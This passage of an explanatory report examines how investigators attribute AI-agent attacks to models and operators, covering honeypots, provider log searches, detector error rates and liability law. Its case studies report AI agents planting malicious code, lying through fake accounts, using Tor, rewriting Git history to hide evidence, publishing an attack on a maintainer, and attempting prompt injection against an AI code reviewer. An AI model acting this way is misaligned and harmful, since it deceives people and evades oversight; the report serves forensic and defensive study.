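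The 81% and 77% are well above the 54% that writing alone achieved on the same trap in the main test, but the concealment test was easier in some ways. It used six models and a single task, and the classifier already had samples of every model doing that task in the same harness. The small difference between 81% and 77% still shows that lying about the name barely changed the writing, but a defender can't assume 77% accuracy against an unknown attacker.

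### From the laboratory to real attackers

The fifteen models tested are a small share of those an attacker could choose, and most have published weights. The researchers included few of the strongest commercial models because those refused to carry out the attacks, and they could use Claude Opus 5 only through a special programme for security work. Criminals may meet the same refusals, which would make the selection more realistic than it looks. But the attack on Hugging Face involved OpenAI's models, so defenders cannot rule out models from the leading companies.

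The tests may also overstate how well the traps work. The researchers refined the traps using five of the 15 models on which they later measured accuracy, choosing the five that were hardest to tell apart. That choice makes sense for improving the traps, but it leaves open how well they work on models that played no part in their design. The tasks were standard in server security testing. Every test of the writing was closed-set, meaning that the correct model was always among the known candidates.

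A honeypot also helps only if the attacker enters it and mistakes it for a real system. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacking agent correctly identified common honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions described what to look for, and 19% of the time when they didn't. They expect any trap to become less useful once people know about it, so they automated the design of new ones. If the garden shop's intruder went straight to the customer database without touching a decoy, the shop would have only the ordinary record of commands. Trace's single exercise is weak evidence that such a record would be enough to identify the model.

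A small deployment of traps on the internet has recorded real attacks. In one attempt, a trap identified the attacker as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness. The researchers had tested neither and had no writing samples from that model, so the identification must have relied on what the agent said about itself. An agent with no instructions to lie would probably have told the truth, but the researchers could not check because they could not see the attacker's machine.

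## How have investigators traced AI-driven incidents to a source?

A honeypot can suggest which model attacked it, but an investigator needs evidence from the attacker's side to confirm this, usually the records of the company that ran the model. Suppose an AI agent breaks into the garden shop's server and copies the customer database. The shop's investigator would start with the server's logs, guess the model or harness, ask the provider to search its records, and try to trace the attack to an account and then a person, though the search can fail at any of these steps.

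### From a log entry to a person

Investigators should copy the logs first, because attackers hide or destroy evidence. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes an agent that spent 34 hours trying to plant malicious code, then rewrote its Git history (the record of changes to the code) when someone challenged it. People also destroy evidence when they delete malicious accounts and files to protect others.

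Agents can also leave more log entries than a person could read in days. Hugging Face used AI to work through the 17,000 events from the July intrusion into its systems in a few hours. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

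Guessing the model mainly helps the investigator decide which company to ask, so the guess need not be precise. Nearly all prominent agent products use GPT, Claude or Gemini, so the shop could ask OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to search their records even if it didn't know which model was involved.

A request that gives only a time is of little use, because a large provider's models are writing commands for many customers at any moment. The shop should send the exact text as well. Suppose its server ran this command at 03:14:07 UTC:

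`tar czf /tmp/hedge-0412.tgz /srv/orders`

If OpenAI's records showed a GPT model writing that command a second or two earlier, and the server's reply arriving in the next prompt, there would be little doubt that the model had driven the attack. OpenAI's clock and the server's might differ slightly, but hardly any other customer's agent would have created a file with that name.

Providers that have kept records can search them on a large scale. In one review, Anthropic scanned transcripts for public network and web addresses, then had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four incidents already known to Anthropic and no others as serious. In those four, Claude had reached the open internet during misconfigured security tests. Four cases are only a small test of the method, but searching for one victim's address should be easier than searching for any sign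 of internet access.

The account that investigators find may belong to a reseller or be registered to a fictitious person. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed different customers' requests. A provider that traced the shop's intruder to one of these accounts would still have to learn from the reseller which customer had sent the command.

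If the intruder ran an open-weight model on a private machine, even correctly identifying the model would lead only to its developer, which has no record of what other people do with their copies. The shop would have to look for the computer itself, perhaps through a cloud host, or hope that the intruder had made a mistake. But people also use open-weight models through paid services, which may have records.

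### Files an attacker left exposed

An attacker exposed their own files by mistake in the campaign that Unit 42 reported in July 2026. The attacker's Hermes Agent started a file server from the home directory in response to a command sent over Telegram. This let anyone on the internet read the agent's settings and session logs, along with the attacker's target lists and API keys (the codes that identify a customer to a provider). Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told IT Brew that the team could read the instructions the attacker was giving to the models.

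Unit 42 could therefore identify the model from the settings instead of inferring it from behaviour. The settings showed that Hermes Agent used DeepSeek through DeepSeek's own paid service. A log from 7 May also showed the model choosing its targets. The model looked for servers running a program called Langflow, found 84, failed to break into the one that seemed vulnerable, and moved on to another program.

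The files also showed that all of DeepSeek's autonomous attacks failed, and that the attacker used conventional scripts and manual work to steal data from three organisations and run commands on 11 other systems. Someone who knew only that DeepSeek had driven the campaign would have wrongly blamed it for these break-ins.

The evidence about the attacker's other tools was weaker. Claude Code's history contained ten entries, mostly connection tests. Codex had permission to work in the folders where the attacker developed exploits, but the attacker had limited how much Codex stored of its responses locally, so Unit 42 could not verify that Codex had done anything there. The attacker also reached both tools through a proxy service and switched off a Claude Code header used for attribution.

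None of these settings could delete OpenAI's own records. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests from an account it believes is linked to the campaign, and that it had disabled the account before Unit 42 shared its findings.

Unit 42 only partly identified the attacker. It published two aliases, knaithe and KnYuan, and placed the attacker in Zhuhai, China. It cited the attacker's GitHub activity, especially a project that uses DeepSeek to find exploitable vulnerabilities in public reports, but did not explain how this linked the attacker to Zhuhai. DeepSeek could presumably have matched the attacker's API key to a customer, but Unit 42 does not mention any contact with DeepSeek.

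### Incidents traced by the providers

Hugging Face had far more evidence than most victims but still could not tell whether its intruder had used a commercial or open-weight model. OpenAI could name the models because it had noticed their unexpected behaviour and investigated it. Its technical report attributes most of the intrusion to an unreleased research model and says GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. No outsider could have had samples of the unreleased model, so even a perfect fingerprinting system could only have ruled out the models it had samples of.

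OpenAI's account is credible partly because the company had little to gain from admitting responsibility, and partly because others have examined the incident. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page report. Breached.company, a security news site, reports that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated on site without payment. It also reports that JFrog, a software company whose product the agents had passed through, published a fourth account. The four accounts agree on the forensic evidence and correct early news reports that a single agent had carried out the attack over one weekend.

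Outsiders have much less evidence to examine in the case Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them.

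Anthropic did not need to identify the model or the harness, because the requests had come through accounts on its own service. Its records showed several operations per second at the peak. They also showed far more data going into Claude than text coming out, which suggests that Claude was sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. From such patterns, Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic could not see any other models the group might have used.

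Anthropic also said that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, which is much harder to show from account records. Anthropic did not explain in the report how it reached this conclusion. The report lists no network addresses, account details or names of victims that other investigators could check against their own logs. That is a serious weakness in a public accusation against a government. Anthropic said it had given information to the authorities, industry partners and some of the affected organisations, which may have helped them respond but does not help a reader judge the claim about China.

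In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using Claude's output to train their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic already knew the model was Claude and was trying to identify who was behind the accounts.

| Company accused | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised requests and shared payment methods; request metadata that led to particular researchers |
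| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

The accounts' behaviour helped Anthropic link them. A single request for careful data analysis looks harmless, but tens of thousands of similar requests from hundreds of accounts suggest a common purpose. Anthropic named the companies using network addresses, metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same activity. It said it had high confidence in all three names.

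Anthropic published none of the underlying records, and it had reasons to want the accusations believed because the three companies are its competitors and it used the findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China. TechInformed reported that none of the three had responded publicly by the time of publication. Fortune described a debate over where illicit distillation ends and standard industry practice begins, which would remain open even if Anthropic had named the right companies.

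Desai and colleagues found that Kimi K3's writing resembles Claude's. This is weak independent evidence against Moonshot, although Kimi could have picked up some of the style from Claude's writing on the internet.

### Two agents seen only from outside

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a pull request from a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun. The agent behind the account, "MJ Rathbun", then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him. Shambaugh had no access to any provider's records, so he had to rely on public information.

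Observers quickly guessed which harness the agent used. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that the account's profile had crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, which are associated with OpenClaw. Anyone can add these emoji to a profile, but the agent's operator later confirmed that it ran on OpenClaw.

GitHub's public activity data gave better evidence that a program was operating the account. In the third part of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh showed that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours into that period. A person wouldn't keep that schedule by hand, but could still have ordered the post with a short message. Shambaugh also plotted the account's activity by time of day, but the pattern probably reflected when the American users it was answering were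 active.

Shambaugh asked anyone claiming to run the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of its accounts. This would prove control of the account without revealing a name. Six days after the attack, someone came forward anonymously and showed they had control by publishing a statement on the agent's blog. They said they had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did, and that they had neither ordered the attack post nor read it beforehand.

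On The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that there was no agent. One clue was the apostrophes, which were curly in the operator's statement but straight in the agent's posts, suggesting that the two were written differently. The operator and the agent also published matching versions of the file that set the agent's personality, but this is weak evidence because the operator could post to the agent's blog.

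No provider has publicly confirmed which model wrote the attack, and the operator's name remains unknown. A provider that still had the record could probably find it easily by searching for the exact text of the post, which is public in full. Shambaugh could not search those records himself, and because several providers were involved, he would not have known which one to ask.

The other agent used a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw, whose profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5". Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, the account attacked at least seven software projects, including some from Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog. Datadog describes the attacker as an AI agent.

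In *hackerbot-claw*, Sharma (2026) used the projects' build logs, which record each step of their automatic checks, to establish much of what the account did. Every attack tried to download and run the same program from the same website. In one Microsoft project, a step that should have taken milliseconds lasted more than two and a half minutes, apparently because the program was running. The shared program and website are good evidence that the attacks had a common source, but they do not show which model was involved.

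Sharma identified the model only from the account's own description and cited no confirmation from Anthropic. InfoQ (2026) also cites the account, which GitHub has since removed, as the source of the model's name. The description may be true, but a person could have written it. The account was asking for cryptocurrency donations, so its owner had a reason to make it sound impressive. Nobody has publicly identified the owner.

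The model targeted in one attack is far better documented. The account tried to trick a project's AI code reviewer into approving malicious changes. The project was running the reviewer itself, so its logs leave no doubt that the model was Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also show that it detected the trick and refused after 14 tool calls costing $0.39.

An attacker's own statement about which model they used may be unreliable. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* reports that a ransomware attacker claimed during negotiations to have used frontier models. The claim may be true, but someone demanding a ransom benefits from seeming more capable.

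### The student who argued with Mythos 5

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) easily identified the source of an attack because it had started the agent itself. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise, for which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, agents took action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Because it knew which model it had used in each run, it could attribute 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

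In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to myNetwork, a program for scanning networks. According to a Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026), Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the code and posted a warning. The account that had submitted it, miraholt31, insisted it was harmless, and a second account, supposedly belonging to a German engineer called Lena Brandt, agreed. Demir began to doubt himself, but he checked the code with Claude and stood by his warning. The project's creator rejected the change.

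Because the other side "was clearly lying", Demir thought he was arguing with a person until AISI contacted him. The maintainer could see the code, the comments and when the accounts posted, but neither the maintainer nor Demir could see the network address behind the accounts. Even GitHub would have had trouble tracing it, because the agent used Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The Tor traffic alerted AISI's own security staff.

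If the maintainer had suspected an AI, the AI's long explanations might have helped identify the model. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that a leading model might have recognised them as Claude's writing, but probably not as Mythos 5's. The writing would not have shown that AISI was involved, so Anthropic would have had to search its records for text such as "miraholt31" to find that out.

Finding AISI's account would still not have explained the attack. Only the transcripts could show that AISI had told the agent to solve a security exercise and had never told it to deceive anyone. Several agents may also share one GitHub account. An agent in the exercise left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

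Reuters had to reconstruct the argument from archived GitHub messages and emails from the time. GitHub had suspended the false accounts and helped AISI remove what the agent had left behind. This protected other users but also removed evidence that an outside investigator would have wanted.

### How much did behaviour contribute?

| Incident | How the model became known | What is known about the operator |
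|---|---|---|
| Unit 42's campaign | Files the attacker exposed by mistake | Two aliases and a city |
| Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI's investigation of its own models | OpenAI |
| Espionage campaign | Accounts on Anthropic's service | A Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic |
| Copying of Claude's output | Accounts on Anthropic's service | Three companies, according to Anthropic |
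| Attack on Shambaugh | Not publicly known | An anonymous person with control of the blog |
| hackerbot-claw | The account's own unconfirmed description | Unknown |
| AISI's test | AISI's own transcripts | AISI |

No investigator in these cases confirmed the model from its behaviour. Behaviour mostly helped answer smaller questions. It showed that a program was at work in the attack on Shambaugh, linked the accounts that were copying Claude, and gave Hugging Face an idea of the harness.

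These incidents are a biased sample because untraced attacks are less likely to become well-known cases linked to a named model. Several also happened before researchers published the best fingerprinting methods. For example, Pasquini and colleagues cite Unit 42's report in their paper on traps, so the paper appeared after both that campaign and the Hugging Face intrusion. None of the public cases here allows a fingerprinting result to be checked against a provider's records, so the accuracy of these methods in real investigations remains untested.

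## How likely is an identification to be wrong?

Without real cases to check against, anyone using these methods has to estimate the chance of error from laboratory tests. That chance also depends on how common the suspected model is.

Suppose the garden shop has a test for one model, model A. The test flags 90% of model A's sessions, but also 2% of everyone else's. Model A drives 1% of the shop's 10,000 agent sessions:

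| Model behind the session | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Any other model | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

Only 90 of the 288 flags (31%) are correct. The test labels 97.9% of all sessions correctly, but a test that never flagged anything would label 99% correctly. If model A drove 30% of the sessions, the same test would raise 2,700 correct flags and 140 wrong ones, so 95% of its flags would be correct.

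A likelihood ratio describes the strength of a clue without reference to how common the model is. It is the chance of seeing the clue if model A drove the session, divided by the chance of seeing it if another model did. For this test it is 0.90 / 0.02 = 45, and

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

Before the test, the odds that model A drove a given session are 1 to 99. After a flag, they are 45 to 99, which is again a 31% chance. Suppose the flagged session also contains a second clue, which appears in all of model A's sessions and in 10% of the others. If the two clues are independent, the second multiplies the odds by 10, to 450 to 99, and the chance that model A drove the session rises to 450/549, or 82%.

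The starting odds may be the least certain figure. If model A drives only 0.5% of the sessions, the 82% drops to 69%. An error of that size is quite possible, since two bot-detection companies' figures for Muse's share of agent traffic in September differed by more than a factor of two.

### When two clues are really one

Suppose the shop's first clue is a gap of about five milliseconds between keystrokes, and the second is the doubled "change" events on the form. Browser Use produces both. If the 198 wrongly flagged sessions were all other models running in Browser Use, they would also show the second clue. The shop would still have 90 right flags and 198 wrong ones, so the chance that a flag is right would stay at 31%.

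The shop therefore has to measure the second clue's ratio among sessions that already show the first. The wording of an email would probably be a better second clue, because Browser Use does not determine it.

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, measured how far such errors overlap. They trained 23 detectors, each to recognise scientific abstracts rewritten by a different model version, and set each to wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts. In total, 11.9% of human abstracts were flagged by at least one detector. That figure would have been about 21% if the detectors' errors were independent and 1% if they were identical, so the detectors shared some of their errors. A shop that ran a separate test for each of 14 models on every session would accumulate false flags in the same way.

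### Where the errors come from

Some error is unavoidable because different models sometimes do the same thing. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the lowest average error that any method can reach when it chooses between two equally likely sources:

lowest error = ½ × (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the sources. It was 0.5 in the earlier example of two models filling in a form field, so even the best possible classifier, given only that field, would pick the wrong model a quarter of the time. More text might lower that error rate.

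A different kind of error occurs when the model responsible is not on the list of candidates. In the open-set tests on browsing agents, detection of absent models was often only slightly better than chance. Li and colleagues let AdaptPrint return "none of these" when its best candidate did not lead the second-best by a set margin. Requiring a wider margin caught more absent models but also rejected more correct identifications.

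A model update can make a reliable test fail. Nakajima and Mizuno had model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts, then tested detectors trained only on a company's earlier versions. For 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors, the detectors still caught at least 85% of the rewrites. The other two were GPT-5, at 26.6%, and Meta's Muse-Glimmer, at 3.8%, down from 99.2% for Llama 4, its predecessor in the study. Both failures occurred where the vocabulary had changed most, so the number of months since the last check was a poor guide to whether a detector still worked. Newer detectors also failed on old models, and those trained on the three latest OpenAI versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. These detectors separated AI text from human text, but a classifier that identifies models by their vocabulary would probably have the same problem.

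A model can also be mistaken for a related one. Li and colleagues tested two versions of Llama 3.1 8B that other developers had trained further, each under six settings. AdaptPrint named the original Llama model in 8 of the 12 tests. Those eight answers correctly identified the model each version was built from, but they would not lead an investigator to whoever ran it. Distillation causes worse errors because it can pass traits between different companies' models. For example, leading models mistook the writing of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 for Claude's.

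Shared infrastructure makes separate products look alike. For example, when FP-Agent used only browser features, it misclassified Browser Use and the Claude extension on a Mac as Atlas Agent.

An agent may also use several models, and Li and colleagues did not test how switching between them affects AdaptPrint. They expect two consecutive questions on one subject to usually reach the same model. That seems reasonable if the service chooses models by subject, but not if it chooses by cost or at random. API-TAIL's audits could usually detect a second model that answered a tenth of the requests, but each audit took 200 requests, so someone with only one email from Errand could not run an audit.

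Finally, somebody may deliberately imitate another source or disguise AI text as human writing. Identification from writing held up well when Pasquini and colleagues told agents to give a false model name, but the agents weren't told to copy another model's style, which would have been a harder test. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that two leading detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI-written abstracts after "humanization", which rewrites AI text to look human.

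### A forged fingerprint at the Winter Olympics

Cyberattack investigators have more experience with planted evidence. In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer wiped computers at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, and researchers soon found links to several hacking groups. Talos, Cisco's threat research team, found these links contradictory. For example, 18.5% of the code matched a tool used by a group called APT3. But that tool was based on Mimikatz, a password-stealing program anyone can download, and Olympic Destroyer's author could have copied from Mimikatz too. Two agent products built on Browser Use would resemble each other for the same reason.

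The strongest clue pointed to Lazarus, a group associated with North Korea. Many Windows programs contain a "Rich header", a hidden record of the tools that built them. According to SecurityWeek, the header in Olympic Destroyer matched Lazarus's malware exactly and appeared in no other file in the security company Kaspersky's database. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* says that its researchers first leaned towards Lazarus.

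They changed their minds after comparing the header with the rest of the program. According to Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, the header listed tools from Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's programming software. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that version came out, and its start-up code could only have come from Visual Studio 2010. Someone had copied the header from Lazarus. Another copy of the malware, apparently built in a hurry after the attack, had a genuine header, probably because its makers forgot to fake it. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) adds that Lazarus protected its malware with passwords of more than 30 characters, while this attacker used "123". SecureWorld reports that US officials later attributed the attack to Sandworm, a Russian group, and charged members of Russian military intelligence.

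The header was so persuasive because it was unlikely to appear by accident, but it was weaker evidence than it seemed because it could be forged. Suppose a program by Lazarus would certainly have this header, and a program by anyone else would have it by accident once in a million times. The likelihood ratio is then a million, meaning the header is a million times more likely if Lazarus wrote the program than if someone else did. But if one in 50 other attackers would copy the header to frame Lazarus, the ratio is only about 50. The chance of forgery limits the strength of the evidence, however rarely a feature appears by accident.

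The same limit applies to the name in a User-Agent line or a "Co-Authored-By: Claude" line in a commit, since anyone can copy either in seconds. Investigators can look for details that an imitator may have forgotten to change, as Kaspersky did.

### Human writers accused of using AI

Institutions that act on such scores in bulk can make many errors, as tests of AI-text detectors show. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, and all seven flagged the same 18. Several early detectors looked for predictable wording, which is also common among people writing in a second language. After the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the detectors flagged an average of only 11.6%.

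Current detectors mistake human writing for AI writing far less often than earlier ones did. Nakajima and Mizuno sent 5,000 human abstracts to Pangram, a leading commercial detector, and it flagged one. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no errors by Pangram or its rival GPTZero on 200 human texts, although a detector with a true error rate of 1.5% would also make no errors on a sample that size about one time in 20. Both studies used public texts, which the detectors' makers may have trained on, so private essays are better evidence. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from the three years before ChatGPT, and the researchers found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often.

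Pangram's miss rate on rewrites ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer, so a clean result is weak evidence that someone didn't use AI. Detectors also often flag text that a person wrote and then polished with AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that Pangram flagged 64 to 80% of lightly edited human abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49%. Those flags would count as correct at a university that bans all AI, but a university that allows grammar correction would be accusing honest students if it relied on them.

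Some institutions relied too heavily on detectors. Bergin (2025), in a report published by the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ, says Australian Catholic University accused about 6,000 students of misconduct in one year, mostly for using AI. The university used a detector made by Turnitin, which had warned against punishing students on the detector's results alone. Y94's *University wrongly accused students of AI cheating using flawed AI detection software* (2025) says the university called the figures "substantially overstated" and said it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigation. It has since dropped the detector. Many students were therefore investigated over referrals that were later dismissed, but the dismissal rate is not the detector's error rate, because the referrals included other offences and the investigations could also have been wrong.

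Adelphi University in New York gave a student's essay a zero after Turnitin scored it as 100% AI-generated. LCW's *Court rules that university must expunge record* (2026) reports that the student had been tutored on the essay through a university programme for students with autism and related disorders. A court found against the university. Steptoe's *AI and plagiarism in higher education* explains that the university had not considered the student's evidence.

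### What a trustworthy report would state

Schnell points out that a score such as "98% AI-generated", which looks like the chance that AI wrote the text, could equally be a share of sentences, a similarity score or a rank among other texts. A report that gives only "GPT-5.4, 98%" is ambiguous in the same way.

Such a report should first list the candidates, with their versions, harnesses and the dates of the recordings. If the evidence fits several candidates, the report should name them all. Pasquini and colleagues' rules for harnesses work this way, using each clue to rule out the harnesses that could not have produced it.

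Error rates are also needed for conditions absent from training, such as a new task or another customer's computer. A score from familiar conditions can be far too optimistic, as FP-Agent's drop on unseen tasks showed. The date of the test matters too. On 30 September 2026, Pangram withdrew the version that Nakajima and Mizuno had recently finished testing, so even their careful figures may not describe its replacement.

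The garden shop's staff might write that they compared the session with November recordings of 14 models in Browser Use. On tasks outside the training data, their test correctly flags 70% of GPT-5.4's sessions and wrongly flags 5% of others. GPT-5.4 drives about a tenth of their agent traffic, so a flag is right about 61% of the time. They would add that the match could also come from a newer GPT model, a model missing from their list or deliberate imitation, and say which of these they had checked.

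The 61% figure is calibrated if about 61 of every 100 identifications given that probability are right. The shop can test this by running agents itself without telling the staff which models it used. It cannot easily run the same test on real attackers, so for them a range of perhaps 40 to 75% would reflect the uncertainty better than a single figure.

### How much evidence is enough?

The shop does not need much certainty to count its visitors. Even the test whose flags were right only 31% of the time can give a good total, because the shop knows how often it errs:

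model A's sessions = (flags − 0.02 × all sessions) / (0.90 − 0.02) = (288 − 200) / 0.88 = 100

The shop should act against a particular visitor if the expected saving is greater than the expected cost. If acting on a correct identification saves £90 and acting on a wrong one costs £10, it should act when the chance of being right is above 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%. If a mistake costs £900, the threshold is 91%.

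| Use | Cost of a mistake | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting or counting traffic | Slightly wrong statistics | One test with known error rates |
| Asking a visitor for an extra check | A minute of an honest customer's time | One flag, even if most flags are wrong |
| Asking a provider to search its records | Some staff time | A plausible guess, with exact text and times |
| Refusing orders or closing an account | A lost sale or an innocent person shut out | Independent clues and a way to appeal |
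| Publicly accusing a company | Lasting damage to its reputation, and perhaps to relations between countries | Provider records or files from the attacker's machine, which others can check |

None of the fingerprinting methods would justify a public accusation by itself. Axios noted that wrongly blaming North Korea for Olympic Destroyer could have led to sanctions or even war. Cisco Talos warned that a mistaken accusation helps the real attacker, who can point to it when correctly accused later.

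## What does an identification establish about legal responsibility?

Suppose the forty disputed orders at the garden shop turn out to be fraud. Someone bought £3,600 of hedge trimmers with stolen card details, the banks took the money back, and the shop has lost the goods. Proving that GPT-5.4 chose every trimmer and filled in every form would not be enough for the shop to recover its money from anyone.

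To win a civil claim, the shop must usually show that a particular defendant did something wrong or supplied something defective, and that this caused the loss.

| Possible defendant | What the model's name shows | What the shop would still have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Its model took part | Carelessness or a defect, and that a reasonable safeguard would have prevented the loss |
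| The provider | Which company to ask, unless the model is open-weight | That it served this account, and could and should have stopped the fraud |
| The harness maker | Nothing | Which harness the agent used, and that a fault in it contributed |
| Errand's maker | Nothing | That the orders came through Errand, and that its checks were inadequate |
| The operator | Nothing | Who the operator was, and that they intended the fraud or were careless |

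Causation would be a problem in any claim against OpenAI, which developed GPT-5.4 and was probably also its provider. If the model had refused, the fraudster could have switched to another one or typed in the orders by hand, and the shop would have lost the same £3,600. Control matters too, because OpenAI can close an account but the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall a downloaded copy. If the shop had reported the first ten orders to OpenAI, with the exact text and times, and the same account had then placed thirty more, the shop would have a much better claim for those thirty.

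The operator is the obvious person to sue, but the same clicks could have come from a fraudster who ordered the trimmers, a thief who took over an honest customer's Errand account, or a malicious web page that hijacked the agent. The shop would need the agent's instructions to tell these apart, and only Errand's maker or the provider is likely to have them.

In California, none of these defendants could escape liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. AB 316, a law in force since January 2026, bars that defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI alleged to have caused the harm. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or blame someone else, and the shop must still prove everything in the last column of the table.

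### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity shows that much can remain in dispute even when everyone agrees which agent was involved. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of its site. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon alleged that Perplexity's agent, Comet, entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself, and that Amazon could not distinguish its activity from a person's. PPC Land reports a more specific allegation, that Comet sent the same User-Agent line as Google Chrome.

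Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to Search Engine Journal, Perplexity responded publicly that an agent working for a user has that user's permissions.

Perplexity also argued in court that its own computers never entered Amazon's, because Comet runs on the user's computer. Comet's assistant takes screenshots of Amazon's pages there and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for the next step. Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout. Amazon replied that Safari only displays pages, while Perplexity's servers direct an assistant that acts autonomously.

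A district judge sided with Amazon in March 2026 and barred Comet from customers' accounts. The hacking law requires a loss of at least $5,000, and the judge accepted that Amazon had spent far more, partly on staff time to detect and block Comet. The cost of identifying an agent can therefore count toward the required loss, although the appeals court did not rule on this point.

On 4 August, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. Judge Smith (2026) wrote for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that the user is the one who "accesses" Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals. Amazon tried again to block Perplexity, but MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court left the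 ruling in place.

The ruling concerns only a temporary ban. The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), or under the hacking law if new facts showed that it had more control over the assistant. They also said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

Much of the court's reasoning depends on where the agent runs. Meta's Muse uses a browser in the cloud, so a cloud computer connects to the shop instead of the customer's own. A court could decide that Meta, unlike Perplexity, enters the shop's computers. If so, evidence that a visit came from the cloud might matter more than the name of the model.

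Amazon has since turned to contract law. In September it blocked Muse, saying that the agent does not identify itself, and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. Amazon tells Muse's users that an unauthorised agent breaks conditions "to which our customers have agreed". To show a breach of terms like these, a shop might need to prove only that an undeclared agent had visited, which is easier than naming the model. But few shops want to sue their customers, who are the ones that agreed to the terms.

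### Defective products in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but they do not have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

Two parts of the directive make this easier when the evidence is on a company's computers. A claimant who has shown that the claim is plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must also presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. It must presume causation if the product was defective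 and the damage is typical of that kind of defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, showing that a defect or a causal link is likely can be enough. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

The garden shop could not use the directive even if it were in the EU, because only individuals can claim. The cardholders could not use it to recover their money either, because it does not cover purely financial loss. It covers death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for business, and loss of data not used for professional purposes.

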